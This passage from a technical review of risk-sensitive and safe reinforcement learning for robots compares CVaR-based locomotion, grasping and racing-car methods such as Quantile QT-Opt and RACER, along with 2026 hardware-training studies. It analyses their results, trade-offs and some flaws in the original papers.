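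Domain randomisation makes it harder to say why a policy transfers. The Go2 policies all trained with the same variation in joint gains and damping and the same observation noise, so randomisation alone can't explain the differences between them. But randomisation determines which errors are in the tail, so CVaR might have had less effect with a narrower range of variation.

The hardware trials also do not show whether PPO with more randomisation would have done as well as the risk-averse policy. Shi and colleagues' simulations suggest that more randomisation cannot simply replace risk-averse training. On flat ground, with a ball rolling in a container on its back, the simulated Aliengo stayed up for 54 per cent of the episode with standard PPO, 23 per cent with wider randomisation and 96 per cent with the risk-averse policy. A trial on one robot that varied both the risk level and the amount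 of randomisation would separate their effects.

### Safety by standing still

A policy can reduce falls by keeping the robot still. When Zeng and Dixit commanded the Go2 to walk at its full speed of 1 m/s, the policy at α = 0.05 did not advance up the ramp, and on the grass it got stuck when a foot caught on a hidden cone. The policy at α = 0.25 took larger steps and got over the cones. In Han and Feng's tests, SPiDR sometimes kept its costs down by stopping completely.

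A robot can also learn to stop walking when its policy is trained without a risk measure. Schneider and colleagues trained an ordinary PPO policy whose reward for following speed commands shrank as the operator asked for more caution. At the most cautious setting that reward was zero, and the robot learned to stop walking.

On a simulated obstacle course, ANYmal walked slowly under its cautious policy and got down steep stairs safely on every attempt, while under the risk-seeking policy it usually fell. With the cautious policy, the robot stood still at a 55 cm barrier that it usually crossed with the risk-seeking one, so it would have needed to go round. An operator with time to spare would probably accept the detour, but if there were no other route, the robot would have failed its task.

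As in WCPG's highway merge, a robot can fail less often simply because it makes fewer attempts. On the 27 cm step, ANYmal failed in four of eight trials with the cautious setting and six of eight with the neutral one. The failure rates per attempt were closer, at four in six and six in seven.

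## Learning from physical experience

ANYmal, the Go2 and the other robots in those trials had finished learning in simulation. When a robot learns in the physical world, every failure can require a repair and a reset. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists slow interaction, costly resets, equipment wear, delayed rewards and safety risks among the problems of physical training. It concludes that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical on real robots.

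The main cause of failures also changes. Suppose the delivery robot tips over every time it takes a certain bend faster than 3 m/s. Chance plays no part, so a well-trained robot never tips over there. A new robot does until it has learned the limit. Stachowicz and Levine argue that such ignorance contributes more to catastrophic failures during training than chance does, and that chance dominates only after the policy has settled.

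An engineer can deal with this by training on data that other policies have gathered, or by making the learner cautious about anything it has not yet learned.

### Half a million stored grasps

Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. Their real-world training used only stored data from 559,642 episodes of up to 20 steps each, collected by robots over five months. Trained policies without added noise produced 39 per cent of the episodes, trained policies with some random actions produced 22 per cent, and a scripted policy with some random actions produced the remaining 39 per cent.

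The method extends QT-Opt, an off-policy form of Q-learning for continuous actions. QT-Opt chooses actions without an actor. It draws a set of candidate actions, scores them with the critic, draws more candidates near the best ones, and executes the highest-scoring one. Bodnar and colleagues replaced the critic's single prediction with quantiles, in one version based on QR-DQN and another based on IQN. The IQN version can score actions with any of the distortion risk measures that Dabney and colleagues had tried on Atari games.

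In the test, each of seven robots completed five rounds of six consecutive attempts at a bin of six objects, for a total of 210 attempts per policy. The simulation column gives average success rates for separate policies trained in a simulator.

| Critic and risk measure | Attitude to risk | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt, mean only | Neutral | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| QR-DQN version, mean | Neutral | 92.3% | 79.5% |
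| IQN version, mean | Neutral | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| IQN version, cumulative probability weighting | Modelled on people | 92.8% | 75.7% |
| IQN version, average of three random levels | Less weight on both tails | – | 80.5% |
| IQN version, Wang at 0.75 | Risk-seeking | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| IQN version, power at -2 | Cautious | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| IQN version, CVaR at α = 0.4 | Cautious | 93.8% | 85.2% |
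| IQN version, Wang at -0.75 | Cautious | 94.2% | 87.6% |

On the real robots, the best cautious policy beat QT-Opt by 17.6 percentage points. The risk-neutral IQN version, which maximises the mean, beat QT-Opt by 12 points. The risk measure added the other 5.6 points, about 1.6 standard errors, and was the best of three cautious measures. All three beat the risk-neutral IQN version both in simulation and on the robots, so caution probably helped a little.

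The cautious policies tended to reposition the gripper or move objects before grasping. With CVaR, the robot sometimes dropped a poorly held object on purpose and tried again, mostly with objects from the corners of the bin. The risk-seeking policy often hit the bin and the objects hard.

Hard contacts sometimes broke the gripper's fingers. The three cautious policies broke one finger in total, the two neutral policies with quantile critics broke four in total, and QT-Opt and the risk-seeking policy broke four each. If caution made no difference among the first five policies, the cautious ones would have had at most one of the five breakages about 9 per cent of the time. The reward included no penalty for broken fingers, so any reduction in breakages was a side effect of gentler grasping.

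Too much caution made the robot less likely to attempt a grasp. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, minus 0.01 for each step. Ignoring discounting, a ten-step attempt returns 0.9 if it succeeds and -0.1 if it fails, while stopping at once returns 0. A risk-neutral robot should therefore attempt a grasp if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Under CVaR, the chance has to be above 64 per cent at α = 0.4 and above 77.5 per cent at α = 0.25, which an untrained robot can't reach. In simulation, the policy at α = 0.25 kept reverting to stopping immediately, and its success rate fluctuated throughout training. On the real robots, cautious policies often searched for an ideal grip on the paper cup sleeves, the hardest objects to grasp, without ever attempting one.

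Stored data also has to include failures, so failures must still happen while the data is collected, even if the final learner never makes them. In a simulated grasping test, none of the methods learned a reasonable policy from data gathered by a nearly optimal policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time. They did much better with data from a scripted policy that succeeded only 46 per cent of the time.

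Bodnar and colleagues state that their quantiles describe randomness in the environment and in the policies that collected the data, not the network's own uncertainty. This limitation mattered less with half a million varied episodes than it would for a robot that starts with none.

### Critics that disagree

RACER, Stachowicz and Levine's system, starts with no driving data and learns while driving a one-tenth-scale car. The car measures its own motion and gets the directions of the next two checkpoints from GPS. Its policy sets the steering and a target speed, and the reward is the car's speed towards the next checkpoint.

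Training repeats four operations:

1. The car drives with its current policy and stores every step.
2. Several critics learn from the stored steps. Each predicts probabilities for a fixed set of returns, as C51 does, and builds its targets from a delayed copy of itself.
3. The algorithm averages the critics' probabilities into one mixture distribution, and the actor moves towards actions whose mixture has a better CVaR.
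4. The algorithm adjusts the car's speed limit to improve the same CVaR.

The critics start with different random weights, and training brings their predictions together only for situations in the data. In other situations their predictions should differ, which makes the mixture distribution wider.

Taking the CVaR of the mixture is more cautious than averaging the critics' separate CVaRs. Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 from the ramp with probability 1, and another predicts -40 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. At α = 0.1, their separate CVaRs are 10 and -40, which average -15. In the mixture, -40 has a probability of 0.1, so it makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes and the CVaR is -40.

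Stachowicz and Levine state as a theorem that the CVaR of a mixture of critics is never above the average of the critics' CVaRs. Their proof confuses a mixture, which picks one critic at random, with a weighted sum of the critics' returns. The theorem is still correct for returns and follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. For any fixed threshold η, the formula's value for the mixture is the average of its values for the critics. Each critic's own CVaR is computed at the best threshold for that critic, so the average of these CVaRs can only be higher or equal.

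One critic's prediction of a crash carries less weight in a larger ensemble. If four critics predict 10 with certainty and only the fifth predicts the possible crash, the mixture gives -40 a probability of 0.04, and its CVaR is -10. If only one of ten critics predicts the possible crash, the CVaR is 0. Disagreement among critics also does not always make the estimate more cautious. Suppose one of two critics predicts 10 or 5 and the other predicts 10 or -5, with equal probability for each outcome. At α = 0.5, the mixture's CVaR and the average of the separate CVaRs are both 0. The ensemble does not protect against a mistake that every critic makes.

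To rely less on the critics happening to disagree, RACER also trains each critic to be uncertain about actions beyond the current limits. An extra loss term spreads the critic's probabilities more evenly over the possible returns for those actions and concentrates them for actions within the limits. With 51 returns from -50 to 50, an even spread has a mean of 0 but a CVaR of about -46 at α = 0.1, which strongly discourages the actor from choosing such actions. Within the limits, however, the term could make the critic underestimate how much returns vary by chance.

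*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) also combines an ensemble with CVaR. Its critics predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over the next stretch of time, and CVaR gives more weight to the pessimistic predictions. CVaR is therefore applied to the spread of the critics' predictions rather than to the distribution of returns. The policy is trained with PPO in simulation.

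RACER's actor chooses each action by the CVaR of the remaining return, the rule that Lim and Malik criticised. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that the optimal policy depends on rewards already collected, but they use one that depends only on the current state. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) instead adds the accumulated cost to the state, then trains an off-policy actor-critic with a quantile critic for the cost.

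### Speed limits that widen

At the start of training, the critics know too little to give useful warnings. RACER therefore begins with a low speed limit, on the assumption that slow driving is usually safe. If the limits are v⁻ and v⁺, with midpoint μ and half-width h, a requested speed a becomes

h × tanh((a - μ)/h) + μ.

This function compresses actor outputs near or beyond the limits and barely changes those well inside them. With limits of 0 and 2 m/s, an output of 3 m/s becomes 1.96 m/s and an output of 1.5 m/s becomes 1.46 m/s. If the upper limit rises to 4 m/s, they become 2.92 and 1.51 m/s. Raising the limit therefore lets the car go much faster where the actor outputs a high speed, while its slower driving stays almost the same.

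Because the function is smooth, the algorithm can calculate how a slightly higher v⁺ would change the CVaR of the mixture. The limit rises where the critics predict that more speed would improve even the worst outcomes. While their predictions for faster driving differ, the CVaR at those speeds is low and the limit does not change. As data from just below the limit accumulate, the critics' predictions for slightly higher speeds can converge.

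RACER's printed pseudocode for CVaR returns the mean, because it clips the cumulative distribution at the tail boundary but then takes differences of the unclipped version. A reimplementation can fix this by taking differences of the clipped version, which gives the exact CVaR, including the right share of a return that straddles the boundary. The experiments evidently did not use the printed version, since changing α changed the results.

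### RACER in simulation and on the car

The simulated tests used a four-wheel-drive vehicle on flat and on bumpy ground, with five training runs of 250,000 steps per method. Failure means a rollover, and speed is the average in m/s at the end of training.

| Method | Flat: failures | Flat: speed | Bumpy: failures | Bumpy: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a learned failure penalty | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
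| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

On flat ground, RACER had 76 per cent fewer failures than SAC. Most of the reduction remained when Stachowicz and Levine removed the epistemic part, so CVaR, the distributional critic and the adaptive limits together account for much of it. Including the epistemic part cut failures by a further 43 per cent, from 122 to 69. The adaptive limits mainly prevented crashes early in training and did not raise the final speed.

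PPO had about 2,750 failures on flat ground in the same number of steps, 40 times as many as RACER, and reached only 2.55 m/s. This suggests how many failures on-policy learning from scratch could cause on a physical car.

RACER was also faster than SAC, although one might expect caution to slow it down. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that rare crashes distort an ordinary critic, because squared errors give outliers a large influence. A learner that crashes less also has fewer outliers to fit. Moderate caution worked best: at α = 0.1 the car was faster than a risk-neutral version and had far fewer failures, while at α = 0.05 or below its speed dropped sharply. (The paper writes these levels as 0.9 and 0.95.)

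In one simulated rollover, only one critic in the ensemble predicted the danger in time. The mean of the mixture stayed high, but its CVaR fell immediately. In another episode, the car began to tip, and the policy prevented a rollover by steering in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do.

The real-car experiment compared RACER with FastRLAP on a figure-of-eight course. FastRLAP is an earlier system from the same group and learns with a version of SAC.

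| Method | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRLAP | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

The paper does not state how many training runs produced these figures or report their spread. Its graph marks individual collisions on one learning curve per method over about 20 minutes, which suggests that each method was run once. If both methods had the same crash rate, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about 34 per cent of the time. The text describes the reduction as "more than half", but the table shows exactly half.

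The speed difference of about 14 per cent is encouraging but has the same weakness, because one training run can easily turn out better than another. The team also did not test RACER on the real car with individual parts removed, so the speed limits alone may explain the absence of fast crashes. The simulated results are much stronger evidence for the epistemic part, and the real-car results mainly show that the whole system can learn on hardware in a short time.

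RACER needs a safe region of actions to start from. A small car can start by driving slowly, but a drone in the air has no equally simple option. Stachowicz and Levine present the method as a way to reduce failures, and say that eliminating them would probably require additional knowledge of the task.

### Was earlier work simulated and on-policy?

Stachowicz and Levine describe three earlier works on risk-sensitive training as simulated and on-policy, but only one is both. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' algorithms for percentile risk are on-policy and ran in simulation. WCPG also ran in simulation but is off-policy. Chapman and colleagues computed safe sets from a known model, so the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not apply to their work.

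Elsewhere, the RACER paper describes earlier work more carefully. It presents WCSAC as an actor-critic method restricted to Gaussian distributions, and it bases its own actor on a similar update. Its introduction to CVaR says that earlier work used either the Gaussian formula or on-policy learning. This still omits off-policy methods with quantile critics, such as DSAC, and the paper does not cite Bodnar and colleagues.

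The table sorts the main works that trained policies with a risk measure.

| Work | Year | Training data | Learning | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues | 2014 | Simulated | On-policy | None |
| Chow and Ghavamzadeh | 2014 | Simulated | On-policy | None |
| Rajeswaran and colleagues | 2016 | Simulated | On-policy | None |
| Bodnar and colleagues | 2019 | Real, stored beforehand | Off-policy | Grasping arms, for data and testing |
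| Tang and colleagues | 2020 | Simulated | Off-policy | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 2021 | Simulated | Off-policy | None |
| Choi and colleagues | 2021 | Simulated | Off-policy | Office robot, testing only |
| Liu and colleagues | 2022 | Simulated | Off-policy | Nano-drone, testing only |
| Schneider and colleagues | 2023 | Simulated | On-policy | ANYmal, testing only |
| Shi and colleagues | 2023 | Simulated | On-policy | Aliengo, testing only |
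| Stachowicz and Levine | 2024 | Real, gathered while learning | Off-policy | Small car, training and testing |
| Zeng and Dixit | 2025 | Simulated | On-policy | Go2, testing only |
| Ju and colleagues | 2026 | Simulated | On-policy | None |

Nearly all the training before RACER took place in simulation, with the work of Bodnar and colleagues as a clear exception. About half of the earlier training was off-policy, and that choice had little to do with simulation, since researchers used both on-policy and off-policy learning in simulators. RACER's more distinctive contribution was to combine a flexible distributional critic, a way to account for what the learner does not know, and learning on a physical machine. Bodnar and colleagues also used a flexible distributional critic and trained on real data, but their final learner did not explore.

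### Hardware training in 2026

Clear examples of robots learning on hardware to maximise the CVaR of their return are still hard to find. Four studies from 2026 trained on physical machines with explicit protection against failure, but they limit the expected cost or the predicted probability of failure instead of maximising CVaR. One possible reason to avoid a pure CVaR objective, according to Zeng and Dixit, is that it gives less weight to high-return trajectories, so the learner may need more interaction.

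In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to a goal. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator and keeps it as a fallback. Before each action, the algorithm adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback, and a penalty for uncertainty. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, the predicted cost is 3 and the penalty is 2, the total is 11 and the car switches to the fallback.

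The uncertainty penalty comes from disagreement within an ensemble of learned models of the car. SOOPER also rewards exploration where the models disagree, but it trains the exploring policy inside the learned model, so many of the reckless attempts happen there instead of on the real car. Over five training runs, the car's final reward was roughly twice that of its starting policy, and the reported average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

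An overlapping group used the same kind of car to test whether disagreement between ensemble members matters. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) required the policy to satisfy the cost limit under every member of an ensemble, while their baseline applied the limit only to the average prediction. Suppose four members predict no cost, one predicts 50, and the limit is 15. The average is 10, so the baseline accepts the policy, but the stricter rule rejects it. Adding members can only tighten the stricter rule, whereas in RACER's mixture a larger ensemble can reduce the influence of one critic's pessimistic prediction.

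The cost on the real car was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so hard crashes counted more than light ones. Both versions started from recorded real driving. Over three runs, the version with the stricter rule stayed within the limit and improved on its starting policy, while the baseline had higher collision costs during training.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the role of ignorance. A robot arm had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected areas of a motherboard. It learned off-policy, starting from 50 successful demonstrations. Before each action, a safety critic estimated the probability of a future violation and its uncertainty about that estimate. If either was too high, a recovery policy took over. Each method had three training sessions of three hours on the real arm.

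| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same learner, no safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery, ordinary safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, risk estimate only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Responding to uncertainty as well as risk cut unsafe events by 53 per cent, a slightly larger cut than the 43 per cent in RACER's simulated test on flat ground. It also raised the success rate, just as RACER's epistemic part raised speed on flat ground. Uncertainty could not replace the risk estimate, however. Across this task and two simulated ones, using both led to 24 per cent fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31 per cent fewer than using uncertainty alone.

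SEVI's critic produces both numbers in one pass through a network, which takes 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble. Either is fast enough for the arm, which acts ten times a second, so the difference in accuracy matters more. In tests with distracting objects and a changed cable layout, SEVI predicted failures with a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent, against 64 for the ensemble. SEVI still caught only 57 per cent of the unsafe trajectories.

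On-policy learning is also possible on hardware if the robot starts with a good enough policy. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot arm with PPO for only 50 episodes on each of three tasks, such as pushing a fragile object around a wall. A learned model predicted failures a few steps ahead, and a recovery policy took control when the predicted risk was too high. The method reduced failures that would need a person's help by 73.1 per cent on average. The graph counts failing steps, so one long collision could count several times.

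Li and colleagues also report an average performance gain of 11.3 per cent, which matches their method's improvement over its own starting returns. By the same calculation, the baseline without failure prediction improved by about 15 per cent, from a lower start. The safer method's final returns were higher on two tasks and slightly lower on the third, so protection seems to have done little harm to performance, but it did not speed up learning.

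These safety layers need examples of failure before training begins. In Li and colleagues' work, operators spent 10 to 20 minutes per task steering the arm into failures by remote control. Shithil and Liu used failure demonstrations to train their critic and another 50 failed attempts to set its thresholds. An operator can choose gentle versions of a failure, which risks much less damage than letting a robot discover failures at full speed. However, the critic then has little evidence about failures the operator did not think to stage.
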